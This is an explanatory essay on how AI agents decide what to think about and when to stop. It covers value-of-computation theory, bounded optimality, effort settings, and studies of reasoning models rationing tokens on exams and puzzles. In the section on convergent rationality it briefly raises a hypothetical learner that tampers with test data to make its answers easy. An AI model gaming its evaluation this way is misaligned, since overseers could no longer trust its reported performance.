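# How advanced AI agents choose what to think about, and what this means for safety

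## What does it mean for an agent to choose what to think about?

Metareasoning is reasoning about which reasoning to do and when to stop. The term applies to any agent, meaning any system that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a chess program, or a language model that can run software and search the web. All of them have limited time and computing power, so thinking about one thing means leaving something else unexamined. Rational metareasoning is the theory of how an agent with these limits should use its computation.

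The theory grew out of work on the limits of rational choice. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021) traces it to Herbert Simon, who observed that a decision maker may lack the time or computing power to find the best decision, even when one exists. I. J. Good later coined the term "type II rationality" for rational choice that takes into account the resources used in deciding. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a general theory for computer programs in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Psychologists then borrowed it to explain how people think. One of them, Griffiths (2020), writes in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that if reasoning is solving a problem, metareasoning is solving the problem of how to solve it.

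For most of this history, engineers designed the rules for how a program used its computation. Language-model agents now make many of these decisions as they run. They may think before answering or answer at once, open one file and ignore another, search, ask a question, or stop. A theory of how an agent should make such decisions might help people predict what capable agents will do. Or it might describe only an ideal, and real systems might fall short of it in ways that can't be predicted from the theory. How useful the theory is for safety depends heavily on which is true.

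### Object level and metalevel

Suppose that a tornado is approaching and an emergency manager must decide which cities to evacuate. She can run slow computer simulations, each of which gives a noisy estimate of the damage to one city, and she does not have time to run them all. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, use this case to separate two kinds of work. Running a simulation and reading off the estimate belongs to the object level, which works on the task itself. Deciding which city to simulate next, and when to stop simulating and give the order, belongs to the metalevel, which decides what work the object level does next. (Hüllermeier and colleagues add a ground level, where the agent carries out its actions. Here that is the evacuation.)

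Good choices at the metalevel can substitute for a great deal of raw computation. Callaway and colleagues cite the chess match that Garry Kasparov lost to the computer Deep Blue by only 3.5 to 2.5. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second and Kasparov about three. The figure for Kasparov can only be a rough estimate, but the gap was clearly huge. The usual explanation for the close score is that Kasparov was better at choosing which positions to examine.

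### The value of a computation

Russell and Wefald's proposal was to treat a computation as an action like any other, with a benefit and a price. The benefit is a better decision at the end. The value of computation (VOC) is the expected improvement in the agent's eventual decision from a computation, minus the computation's cost. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write it this way:

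$$\mathrm{VOC}(c,b)=\mathbb{E}_{P(b'\mid c)}\Big[\max_{a'}\,\mathbb{E}[U(a')\mid b']-\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid b]\Big]-\mathrm{cost}(c)$$

Here *b* stands for what the agent believes now and *U(a)* for how good action *a* would turn out to be. The computation *c* would move the agent to some new belief *b′*. The first term in the large brackets is how good an outcome the agent would then expect from the action that looks best, and the second is how good an outcome it expects if it acts now on its present beliefs. Since the agent cannot know which new belief it will reach, the formula averages over the possibilities. The agent should do the computation with the highest VOC, and when no computation has a positive VOC, it should stop thinking and act.

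For example, an agent might have to choose between action A, which is worth 10 for certain, and action B, which is equally likely to be worth 16 or 0 and so is worth 8 on average. If the agent acts at once, it takes A and gets 10. If it first runs a computation that reveals B's value, then half the time it switches to B and gets 16, and otherwise it stays with A and gets 10. The average result is 13, an improvement of 3. If running the computation subtracts 1 from the result, its value of computation (VOC) is 2 and the agent should run it. If running it subtracts 4, the VOC is −1 and the agent should take A without running it.

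All of the gain comes from cases where the agent changes its mind. If B were worth either 9 or 7, its average would still be 8, but the agent would choose A either way, so the computation would gain nothing. If A were worth 8, the same as B's average, the computation in the original example would gain 4. An agent that followed the rule would therefore put its effort into close decisions with a lot at stake, and none into questions whose answers could not change what it does, however interesting they are.

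The improvement of 3, with no cost subtracted, is called the value of information (VOI) when it comes from learning something about the world. Bayesian decision theory had this concept before there was any theory of metareasoning. If the agent could find out B's value by asking somebody, the VOI of the answer would be the same 3. Callaway and colleagues also use the term for computations, and note that the one-step VOI is the one-step VOC with the cost added back. But a calculation only draws out what the agent's information already implied, so a reasoner with unlimited computing power would gain nothing from it, though it could still gain from asking.

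The formula above is "one-step" because it values a computation only by its effect on the decision the agent would make immediately afterwards. Suppose the perfect computation is replaced with a noisy one that reports correctly on B 60 percent of the time. A single favourable report raises B's expected worth from 8 to 9.6, which is still below 10, so one run can never change the decision and its one-step value before cost is zero. Two runs will both be favourable 26 percent of the time, raising B's expected worth to about 11.1. The pair is therefore worth about 0.28 before cost, which exceeds its total cost of 0.2 if the cost per run is 0.1. An agent that looked only one step ahead would never do the first run. The emergency manager would make the same mistake by looking only one step ahead when no single simulation can show that a city is safe but two together could. Russell and Wefald's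 full definition avoids this by counting the improvement from doing *c* and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of the whole sequence.

Horvitz and Breese point out in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* that deciding how to decide also uses computation, which is then unavailable for the task itself. Real agents therefore rely on learned or approximate rules. A related ideal, bounded optimality, applies to whole programs rather than single computations. A program is boundedly optimal if it is the best one that a given machine can run in a given environment.

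### Where a present-day system makes the choice

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. It writes in word pieces called tokens. Test-time compute is the computation a system uses while answering, rather than during training, and developers often count it in tokens. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, a model may generate anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem.

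The classical design has a separate program for the metalevel. In a reasoning model, one network both produces the reasoning and determines when it ends, so engineers have no separate module in which to look up the estimated value of a computation. When people say that such a system "chose" to think about something, they may therefore mean any of three things.

People who say an agent chooses what to think about may mean that it has a disposition fixed by training. The model produces text one token at a time, and the probability that it stops reasoning depends on the text so far and on what was rewarded in training. A model can spend 200 tokens on a sum and 20,000 on a proof without any internal process that compares the benefit of more reasoning with the tokens it would use. Trainers can aim for a sensible disposition (De Sabbata and colleagues reward a model for reasoning that helps enough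 to justify its length), but the trained model does not have to make that comparison itself. Changing the disposition itself requires retraining the model.

They may also mean a decision that the model writes out in its reasoning, such as to check the second case first because it looks harder. This comes closest to what Russell and Wefald had in mind, since the text names alternatives and everything the model writes afterwards depends on it. Models can make such decisions between actions as well as before them. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a page of instructions for programmers, Claude can reflect on the result of each tool call before deciding on the next step. Outsiders cannot always read these decisions. OpenAI, for example, hides its models' raw reasoning and offers summaries instead. A model may also write down a plan and then not follow it.

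The third possibility is that the choice is made in the harness, the software around a model that runs its calls, tools, memory and helper agents. A controller in the harness may break a job into parts, assign each part to a helper and set how much thinking each part gets. Some controllers are very simple. Anthropic describes a harness that uses one added sentence to ask the model to think hard on planning steps, and another to ask for a direct answer on routine confirmations. Other controllers leave the choice to a model. A June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Effort* page describes a mode of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, that combines a high effort setting with standing permission to launch workflows of several agents. In that mode, the model decides when to use the workflows that the harness makes available.

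A single run can involve all three. Suppose a programming agent has to fix a bug. The harness passes the job to a helper on a low effort setting, the helper writes that it will read the tests first, and its trained disposition leads it to stop reasoning after a paragraph. If the bug remains, any of the three may be the cause. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* recommends a more capable model if Claude had what it needed and tried but still got the answer wrong, and a higher effort level if Claude skipped a file, did not run the tests or gave up partway. In the vocabulary of metareasoning, the first is an object-level failure and the second is a metalevel one.

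### Who controls how much a model thinks

The main control in late 2026 is the effort setting. Anthropic's current models take five levels (low, medium, high, xhigh and max). OpenAI's list also includes "none" and "minimal", though few models accept all seven. Developers set the level in each request, and on many recent models they can change it partway through a conversation. The defaults below come from the later version of Anthropic's *Effort* page and from OpenAI's model notes.

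| Model | Default effort | Can the programmer switch thinking off? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | high | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | medium | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | high | In part: up to high effort, it can reply without thinking first |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | medium | Yes, up to high effort |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | medium | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | medium | Yes |

An effort level strongly influences how much a model thinks but doesn't fix the amount. Anthropic calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At a low level, the model still thinks about a hard enough problem, but less than it would at a higher one. OpenAI likewise says that its models adapt within each level, using fewer tokens for simple tasks. Anthropic calls this adaptive thinking, and says the model "decides for itself whether to think and how much". "Always on" therefore means that the programmer cannot turn thinking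 off, though the model can still skip it at lower levels when a request looks easy. These are the companies' accounts of how their controls should work, and they don't establish that the models judge difficulty well.

Programmers have one firm control, a cap on the total number of tokens in a response, including thinking. The cap limits spending but doesn't improve how the model allocates its tokens. OpenAI warns that a model can reach the limit while still reasoning, leaving the customer to pay for thinking without getting an answer, and suggests initially leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens. Anthropic also offers an advisory token budget for a whole agentic task. Programmers can also add instructions to the prompt, such as telling the model to think only when it will clearly improve the answer, though Anthropic cautions that the effect can depend on the exact wording.

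People who use the Claude apps have fewer controls. They can set an effort level and use a switch for thinking, but Anthropic's help page lists six models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, on which the switch cannot turn thinking off.

Over successive versions of Claude Opus, the decision about whether and how much to think has moved from the programmer towards the model. With Opus 4.5, a programmer could set a thinking budget in tokens. Opus 4.8 did not think unless the programmer enabled thinking, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, while Opus 5 uses adaptive thinking by default. Opus 5.5 returns an error if a programmer tries to turn thinking off.

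Effort levels and caps also directly control only how much work the model does. They have some indirect effect on what it works on, because effort covers tool calls as well as reasoning. Anthropic notes that at the low setting, Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check in long agent prompts. But no setting on either company's list specifies which questions the model should take up. Programmers can influence that through the prompt and the harness, and the model decides the rest as it works.

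## Can optimality theory forecast how agents will spend computation?

Real agents can only approximate the ideal rule for choosing computations, so forecasting what they will do requires a standard that a real machine could meet. Bounded optimality is the leading candidate, and its formal definition shows why it might predict agents' behavior and where those predictions could fail.

### From the best action to the best program

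In 1995, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, described an agent as a function *f* that takes everything the agent has perceived so far and returns its next action. Running the agent in a set of environments **E**, some more likely than others, produces an average score *V*. A perfectly rational agent has the function with the highest score:

$$f_{\mathrm{opt}}=\arg\max_{f}\,V(f,\mathbf{E})$$

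This definition optimizes over all functions, including those that no machine could compute in time. A chess program that searched every line to the end of the game would find the best move in each position but lose on time. The definition does not account for how long a choice takes, so a perfectly rational player never loses this way.

Optimal metareasoning accounts for the time and computation that thinking takes, but for each decision the agent has to find the best sequence of computations together with the action they lead to. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) reports that, for a standard class of planning problems, optimal metareasoning takes appreciably more computation than solving the planning problem itself. The agent would then have to reason about how much to metareason, and so on without end.

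Russell and Subramanian's answer was to optimise the program as a whole. If *M* is the machine and $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of all programs it can run, the bounded-optimal program is

$$l_{\mathrm{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}\,V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$$

The world keeps changing while the program computes, so the score already reflects the effects of any delay. A designer can look for the best program in advance, which ends the regress. The machine can run only finitely many programs, so at least one must be the best, even if nobody knows which.

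Russell and Subramanian illustrated the idea with a simulated mail sorter that uses neural networks to read the postcode on each letter. Slower networks are more accurate, but the next letter may arrive before a slow one finishes. The best program runs a quick network first, then slower ones, and uses the best result it has when the next letter arrives. With a letter every ten seconds on average, it did about 7 percent better than the best single network on the same hardware. The program never estimates the value of a computation (VOC) while it runs, because the researchers did the calculation beforehand. An agent can therefore use its computation well without reasoning about how to use it, and the same could be true of a language model whose stopping habits come from training.

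### Why a norm might work as a forecast

The definition describes the best program but gives no reason to expect that a real agent runs it. The usual reason given is selection. Training changes a model's parameters to raise its score. If the score reflects both answer quality and the computation used, training should favour changes that save computation without making answers worse. Competition adds pressure because developers drop versions that cost more for the same work and customers move to cheaper products. After enough rounds of selection, the surviving agents should allocate computation roughly as a bounded-optimal program would. An outsider could then forecast their behaviour from the payoffs they face and the price of computation, much as an economist can predict that an airline will cut some flights when fuel prices rise without knowing how the airline makes decisions.

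Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, similarly proposed replacing the perfectly rational agents in economic models of markets with bounded-optimal ones. He also suggested that evolution may have made the human brain close to optimal for the environments people live in.

Russell and Subramanian proved that learning can bring some simple agents close to optimal. With high probability, a program assembled from learned rules will score at most ε + 2ε<sub>q</sub> below the best possible program. Here ε is the most by which a learned rule falls short of the best rule with the same running time, and ε<sub>q</sub> is the largest error in estimating how good a rule is. Both shrink with more training examples. But the theorem only covers programs that run a list of rules in order, on separate episodes drawn from a fixed distribution, so it doesn't apply to a large neural network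 that acts over many steps in a changing world.

Even if selection works, the forecaster has to know which limits the agent faces. Griffiths gives the example of the Rubik's cube. Researchers have found the shortest solution from every starting position, and none takes more than 20 moves, but storing these solutions takes a very large lookup table. The fastest human solvers use around 50 moves, following methods that fit in a short booklet. Each approach suits the memory its user has. A forecast that assumed human limits would be wrong about a machine that can store the table, and many forecasts about AI systems probably start from how a person would solve the problem.

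### A model of when to stop

To get numbers out of the theory, suppose an agent is working on one problem and that its chance of having the right answer after *t* tokens is 1 − exp(−*t*/τ). The quantity τ measures difficulty: after τ tokens the chance is about 63 percent. A right answer is worth *V* and each token costs *c*, so the expected result is

$$V\left(1-e^{-t/\tau}\right)-ct$$

Horvitz and Breese analysed the same curve in 1990, with seconds in place of tokens. Each further token adds less than the one before, and the agent should stop when the next token would add only as much as it costs. Setting the two equal gives

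$$t^{*}=\tau\,\ln\!\left(\frac{V}{c\tau}\right)$$

If *V* is no greater than *c*τ, even the first token adds no more than *c* in expected value, so the agent should not start. Otherwise, the chance of success at the best stopping point is 1 − *c*τ/*V*.

| Case | V | c | τ | Best stopping time (tokens) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 0.0001 | 1,000 | about 2,300 | 90% |
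| Prize doubled | 2 | 0.0001 | 1,000 | about 3,000 | 95% |
| Price doubled | 1 | 0.0002 | 1,000 | about 1,600 | 80% |
| Twice as hard | 1 | 0.0001 | 2,000 | about 3,200 | 80% |
| Five times as hard | 1 | 0.0001 | 5,000 | about 3,500 | 50% |
| Nine times as hard | 1 | 0.0001 | 9,000 | about 950 | 10% |
| Ten times as hard | 1 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0 | 0% |

Effort should rise as the stakes rise and fall as computation gets more expensive. As problems get harder, effort should rise until difficulty reaches about 3,700 in this example, then collapse. The collapse is the most useful prediction to test, because almost any account of thinking would predict more work on harder problems, but this one also predicts that the agent will eventually give up. Near that point, effort should be very sensitive to other factors. Doubling the prize on the hardest problem in the table raises the optimal stopping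 time from zero to about 6,900 tokens. In one of Horvitz and Breese's examples, doubling the penalty for delay cuts the ideal thinking time from 9.16 seconds to 2.23.

These predictions assume that the agent cannot tell whether its current answer is right. If it can check, for instance by running a program's tests, it should stop as soon as it succeeds. Under this curve, an agent that has not yet succeeded has the same chance of succeeding with each new token, so if the first token was worth generating, the next one is too. The agent should therefore continue until it succeeds, which takes τ tokens on average. Doubling the prize changes its effort only if the problem was not worth starting before. So the link between stakes and effort should be weaker in programming with good tests than in writing a legal opinion. An agent that did not know τ would also spend some tokens on hopeless problems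 before recognizing them, so a sudden collapse in effort would become more gradual.

### What the forecast takes for granted

The model assumes a penalty *c* for each token, which training may not include. A developer who rewards only correct answers has in effect set *c* to zero. As *c* approaches zero, the best stopping time grows without limit, so the forecast is that an agent trained this way will think until it reaches its cap. Such training setups are common. Hüllermeier and colleagues note that standard machine learning rarely makes limits on time or computation explicit.

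Some developers add a penalty for computation later, as De Sabbata and colleagues did. *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes models that reach the correct answer and then do long, unnecessary checks, which further training can reduce. *SmartThinker* (2026) uses the model's own attempts during training to estimate the best length for each prompt, then trains toward that length. It also warns that too short a target on a hard question can make the model's reasoning less accurate. Two labs could therefore train equally capable models with quite different penalties, and a forecaster who did not know the penalties could not predict how long either model would think.

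Models can also act as if computation were penalized when nobody has set a penalty. *DRQA* (2025) reports that reasoning models write much less in total when they get several questions together than when they get each one separately. It attributes this to the questions competing for room in the same context. That may be right, but the stopping-time model can't predict the size of the effect.

Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) argue in *Are More Tokens Rational?* that efficient use of resources emerges when models spend more computation on reasoning, even without a reward for saving it. They gave language models puzzles with between 3 and 16 candidate variables and a set of trials, and asked which two variables determined the outcome. A solver can test the pairs one at a time, or go through the trials and eliminate every pair that does not fit. Testing requires keeping track of only one pair at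 a time, while elimination requires keeping track of all the pairs that remain. A second language model, which agreed with human labels 86 percent of the time on a test set, classified the method in each answer. As the number of variables grew, the models switched from testing pairs to elimination.

The experiment shows models fitting their method to the problem, but it is weaker evidence that they weigh accuracy against computation. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 stayed close to perfect accuracy throughout, and the models wrote more as the puzzles got bigger. The puzzles never became hard enough to test whether a model would give up when further effort was no longer worthwhile.

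Stopping early also doesn't prove that an agent is saving tokens. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) predicts from a theoretical analysis that accuracy is highest at a certain length of reasoning, because longer reasoning can make a model more likely to be wrong. If so, a model could learn to stop even without a penalty for using tokens, and the curve in the stopping-time model, which only rises, has the wrong shape for some tasks.

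Training can also reward length by accident. If a training method spreads the penalty for a wrong answer evenly over its tokens, each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in one of 1,000 tokens. A model could learn from this to write at length whenever it was likely to fail. Its effort would then keep rising on the hardest problems, where the stopping-time model predicts that effort will collapse. An observer might mistake the extra length for persistence.

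Agents may also face different conditions in use than in training. If every training problem gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, the model never meets a case where higher stakes call for more thought, so selection cannot teach it to respond to stakes. It might still do so, perhaps because it has read about people being careful with important decisions, but selection would not explain that. Likewise, selection cannot teach the model to respond to changes in the penalty for using computation if that penalty never changes in training. An effort setting could stand in for the penalty if developers trained the model with different rewards at different settings. Without such variation in training, selection supports only the part of the forecast about difficulty.

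### Hard problems about hard problems

Selection also has to find the good program, and dividing up thinking time can be hard. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm imagine a newspaper company that must plan delivery routes for three cities by 5 a.m. The company knows exactly how much each hour of computing will save in each city. With five hours, the best plan saves 2.5, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, the best plan saves 4 by spending all six on the third city. One more hour changes the whole allocation, so there is no simple way to extend a good five-hour plan into a good six-hour plan.

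They proved that this kind of problem is NP-complete, which means roughly that every known exact method can take impractically long on some large cases. Choosing which of several actions to evaluate first is at least as hard, even when each action needs only one yes-or-no test. Choosing which questions to ask to work out one's situation can be harder still.

These results concern worst cases, and Conitzer and Sandholm did not intend them as an argument against metareasoning. Dividing the time is easy if each extra hour on a problem always brings less improvement than the hour before, as the stopping-time model assumes. But they point out that real algorithms often have a set-up phase in which nothing improves. For example, a programming agent may have to understand a large codebase before it can fix anything, so its first 5,000 tokens may be useless without the next 5,000.

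A bounded-optimal program still exists in these cases, since it only has to be the best program the machine can run. But it will sometimes divide its time badly, and the forecaster would have to predict those mistakes. Das notes that finding the best program is itself intractable for most realistic problems, and proposes that modellers use the best known one. This is practical, but it means the forecast changes whenever someone invents a better algorithm.

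### Does capability bring rationality?

A stronger version of the selection argument is that agents become more rational as they become more capable, whatever their designers intended. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, called this "convergent rationality" in a 2019 essay, *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, and gave several reasons to doubt it. One comes from supervised learning, in which a program learns to predict labels from examples. A program whose only goal was accuracy would tamper with the test data, if it could, to make every answer easy. In Krueger's experience, supervised learning programs do not do this even when they can.

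Krueger also argued that rationality is more or less a design choice. Developers can build an agent that considers only the immediate future, or give it a false picture of the world that it cannot revise. Such an agent might improve itself a great deal and still never get past the limit its design imposes. He compares this to counting, where someone who keeps adding one reaches ever larger numbers but never infinity. An agent that permanently misjudges how much computation its thinking uses could likewise become very capable and still waste computation.

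A commenter on the essay replies that agents able to examine their own reasoning will remove its flaws. The commenter imagines an agent that is rational except for an unshakeable belief that 51 is prime. If it built a successor, it would have no reason to build in the belief, because it would expect any intelligent agent to discover something so obvious. The successor would find that 51 is 3 times 17. The commenter admits that the example starts with an agent that is already almost rational, so it provides little evidence about systems that are not.

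A better reply relies on developers' incentives rather than the agent's inner tendencies. Developers will keep building and improving goal-directed agents that choose their actions well, because such agents are often the most effective way to get things done. Krueger wanted to keep this incentive separate from convergent rationality, but he agreed that it was the larger source of risk. The incentive is especially strong for computation, because developers pay for every token and can easily count tokens and compare the count with the results, whereas many other kinds of irrationality are hard even to notice.

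Still, this supports a weaker forecast than the original one. It gives good reason to expect developers to reduce measurable waste on the kinds of task they test. It does not show how close to optimal an agent will be at any given time, or that the agent will use computation efficiently on tasks nobody has tested.

### When a forecast cannot fail

*Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) explains that psychologists who use optimality theory treat mental limits as part of the problem a person is solving, rather than as departures from rationality. This is reasonable when researchers can measure the limits separately. But if they work backwards from what an agent does to the limits that would make it optimal, almost any behaviour will turn out to be optimal.

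The stopping-time model makes this easy to see. Rearranging its formula gives the price at which any stopping time *t* above zero would be the best one:

$$c=\frac{V}{\tau}\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

In the starting problem, where *V* = 1 and τ = 1,000, an agent that uses 500 tokens is optimal if the price is about 0.0006 per token, and an agent that uses 5,000 is optimal if the price is about 0.0000067. For any number of tokens an agent is observed to use, there is a price that makes that number optimal.

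Something similar happens in the experiment by Hu and colleagues. In some puzzles the outcome was positive when exactly one of the two variables was on, and in others when both or neither were. In these puzzles each trial rules out fewer pairs, and the Qwen models almost never switched to elimination. Hu and colleagues say that testing pairs is the "resource-optimal choice" if keeping track of the remaining possibilities uses more resources than checking them one by one. But they did not measure the resources that keeping track uses. If the models had switched, one could have called that optimal too, by assuming that keeping track uses few resources.

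Das describes another way to defend the theory. A method that looks wasteful on one kind of problem may be part of a program that is optimal over a much wider range of problems, because a better method would use up resources the agent needs elsewhere. This may well be true of people and general-purpose AI systems. But unless someone specifies the range of problems beforehand, a defender can always widen it until the apparent mistake disappears.

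To make the theory testable, researchers can fix the costs before looking at the behaviour, or estimate them from one set of problems and use them to predict behaviour on another. They can measure τ by making a model stop at different lengths and recording how often it is right. If the model spends 5,000 tokens on the starting problem when it decides for itself when to stop, the implied cost of 0.0000067 per token predicts about 8,600 tokens on a problem that is twice as hard and equally valuable. If it spends 5,000 on that problem too, the forecast has failed, and choosing a new cost to match the result would hide the failure.

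## Do current reasoning models ration their thinking well?

The stopping-time model predicts that effort will rise with the stakes, fall as tokens get more expensive, and rise with difficulty only up to a point. One way to test these predictions is to give a reasoning model an exam with a point value beside each question and a single allowance of reasoning tokens for the whole exam.

### One budget for the whole exam

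Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave exams like this to seven reasoning models. Two were preview versions of DeepSeek-V4, and the other five were smaller models that the researchers ran themselves (two small versions of DeepSeek R1 and three sizes of Qwen3). Each exam had 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. The model saw all the questions and point values at the start and knew its total budget. It could work in any order, skip questions, or come back to them. For each exam length, the researchers assembled 50 sets of questions, then reused them with different orders and point values to see how these changes affected the models' behavior.

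To measure effort, they split each model's reasoning by the question labels in it and counted the tokens under each label. This method is approximate but works for most of the texts. The table shows the correlation between effort and each of three features of a question, averaged over the seven models. A correlation of 1 would mean that effort rose in perfect step with the feature, and 0 would mean no relation.

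| Correlation of effort with | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The prediction about stakes fit the models' behavior poorly. Questions were worth between 1 and 15 points. According to the stopping-time model, if a question is not quite worth attempting at 1 point, then at 15 points it should get enough thought for a 93 percent chance of success, provided each token is still worth the same number of points. The reasoning models hardly distinguished between 1-point and 15-point questions, and they did not start with the more valuable ones. This would be less surprising if their training had rewarded every correct answer equally.

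These exams did not explicitly penalize token use, but tokens spent on one question were unavailable for the others, which mattered more as more questions shared the same budget. A model that rationed well would respond by skipping the questions that offered the fewest points for the work. The models did skip more questions in longer exams. The five smaller ones did substantial work on 80 percent of the questions in the shortest exams and 40 percent in the longest, where they spent no tokens on about half. But they mostly skipped whichever questions came last. DeepSeek-V4 Flash worked on about the same number of questions in a 10-question exam (4.5 on average) as in a 20-question exam (4.7).

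It is harder to judge how well the models responded to difficulty. They spent more tokens on harder questions, but this link weakened as exams grew longer. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were reacting rather than planning, and that once they started a hard question they kept going for as long as the budget allowed. That may be right, but a model that rationed its tokens well could produce the same result, because it should abandon some of the hardest questions when tokens are scarce. We would need to look at which questions the models chose to tell these explanations apart.

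### Did the models pick the right questions?

Choosing exam questions under a token limit resembles packing a knapsack, where the best items are roughly those with the most value for their weight. To estimate each question's weight in tokens, Fan and colleagues gave each model every question on its own, with a limit of 40,960 tokens. A question's value density is its points divided by the number of tokens the model used, or zero if the model got it wrong.

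They then compared the questions each model had worked on in the exam with an equal number of the densest questions. In 10-question exams with random point values, running from easy to hard, the overlap was 59 percent, the same as if the questions had been picked at random. The overlap with the questions printed first was 76 percent. On average, a model used 32 percent of its reasoning tokens on questions it had failed with the larger budget.

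This standard uses hindsight, because a model taking an exam lacks information about how much thinking each question will take. One attempt per question is also a noisy measure of that amount. Still, a model that can predict it with any useful accuracy should beat chance, and on average these models did not.

Answering exam questions in printed order can lose a model points. In one version of the exam the easiest questions carried the most points, so a model given the hard questions first should have skipped ahead. The two DeepSeek-V4 models, the strongest in the study, mostly carried on in order, and on average scored 16 and 19 percentage points less than when the easy questions came first. The smaller models lost little or nothing. Qwen3-32B tended to work backwards when the hard questions came first, and scored 40.7 percent, against 38.7 percent when the easy ones did. Reasoning models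 therefore don't all respond only to position, since some of the Qwen models rearranged their work when the order was bad enough.

Prompting the models to plan led them to spread their tokens more evenly, but not to favor any particular questions. In some exams, the researchers told the models that questions differed in difficulty and in how many tokens they required, and that they should plan their token use wisely. The five smaller models then worked on 54 percent of the questions in the longest exams, up from 40 percent. But the correlation between effort and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08, and the order of work barely changed. Telling the models that they could skip questions had a similar but smaller effect.

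Spreading tokens evenly isn't a bad policy, as it happens. The researchers also gave the models each question separately, with an equal share of the budget. In 5-question exams the models scored an average of 2.6 percentage points higher when they divided the budget themselves. In 20-question exams all seven scored lower, by an average of 5 points. A few lines of code that divided the tokens equally, with no idea which questions were hard or valuable, might therefore have done better than the models on long exams. (Part of the advantage may come from not having 19 other questions in view.)

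Four of the models showed the same pattern when they had to predict the output of short Python functions. They worked through the functions in almost exactly the printed order (a correlation of 0.99), and the effort they spent on each one was unrelated to the points it was worth. But the study included no closed models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and these companies may train their models to allocate effort well.

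### Planning before starting

*TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) tested 20 models, including closed ones such as versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5. Ten of the 20 were tested both with and without extended reasoning. The study asked each model to commit to a plan for dividing its effort before it started work, instead of observing how it divided its effort along the way.

Each model first attempted every problem once, and the researchers recorded whether it succeeded and how many tokens it used. They then showed it a pool of up to 30 of these problems and gave it a token budget. In the main comparison, the budget was half the tokens the model had used on the whole pool. The model had to list which problems it would attempt, in what order, and with how many tokens each. The researchers scored this plan against the recorded attempts. A score of 0 meant that the plan did no better than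 a random order, and 1 meant that it matched a planner who knew every result and token count in advance.

The average score was 0.10 when only the choice and order of problems counted. It was −0.60 when the token allocations were binding, meaning that a problem earned a point only if its allocation covered the recorded token use. The second score is somewhat unfair to the models, because an allocation one token too small earned nothing, and the recorded token use came from a single attempt that could easily have been longer or shorter. The random orders used for comparison also didn't have to obey the binding rule.

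Even so, the models were poor at estimating how much of the budget each problem would need. When Al Nazi and Roy Dipta kept each plan's choice and order of problems but gave every chosen problem an equal share of the budget, the change closed 57 percent of the gap between the two scores. The models would have done better without estimating, much as in the long exams. Misjudging which problems were solvable can't be the whole explanation, because plans with binding allocations did worse than a random order in 66 of 71 cases even when the model had already solved every problem in the pool.

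Stronger problem solvers were not reliably better planners, which casts some doubt on the idea that agents become more rational in general as they become more capable. Extended reasoning generally raised accuracy, but it improved plans for only some models. It also helped models recognize questions with no answer. The ten models that ran in both modes left out an average of 26 percent of these questions without extended reasoning and 47 percent with it. The experiment didn't test how models respond to different stakes, because every problem was worth one point.

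### How effort changes with difficulty

The evidence that models think more about harder questions is better for single problems. *Think Fast* (2026) found that models tend to use more reasoning tokens on questions they are less likely to get right without reasoning. The rank correlation between token use and accuracy without reasoning was about −0.7 for OpenAI's o3-mini, the strongest of five models.

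The prediction that effort eventually collapses also has some support. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple gave DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini puzzles and raised the difficulty step by step. In most of the experiments, the models used more tokens as the puzzles got harder, up to a threshold that differed between models, and then used fewer. They were far below their token limits when the decline began. The paper calls the decline counterintuitive and treats it as a limit on how these models think.

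The stopping-time model, however, predicts that an agent will give up on hopeless problems. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which repeated and modified the experiments, gives roughly this account of the behavior, saying that models spend more tokens on problems they believe they can solve and far fewer when a task seems beyond them. But it appears to infer what the models believe from how many tokens they spend, so no result could count against the explanation. A better test would ask the model to estimate its chance of success before it started, or raise the reward for solving puzzles just past the threshold and see whether token use rose again.

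The exam results are a reason to doubt that models give up wisely. A model that could recognize hopeless problems would not spend almost a third of its tokens on questions it can't answer. Both results could be true if models give up based on how a problem looks, for example when a puzzle obviously takes an enormous number of moves. A competition problem can be just as impossible for the model but look ordinary. The three models in the Apple study date from early 2025, so the experiment is worth repeating on newer ones.

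Other researchers have compared models with people, who usually take longer over harder questions. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) uses questions that ask for the most plausible explanation of some facts. Longer questions take people more time to read, so the analysis removes the effect of length. The token counts of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, still rose and fell with human response times. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) looks at dilemmas in content moderation and notes that systems with quite different internals can allocate effort in similar ways if each adapts to the structure of the task.

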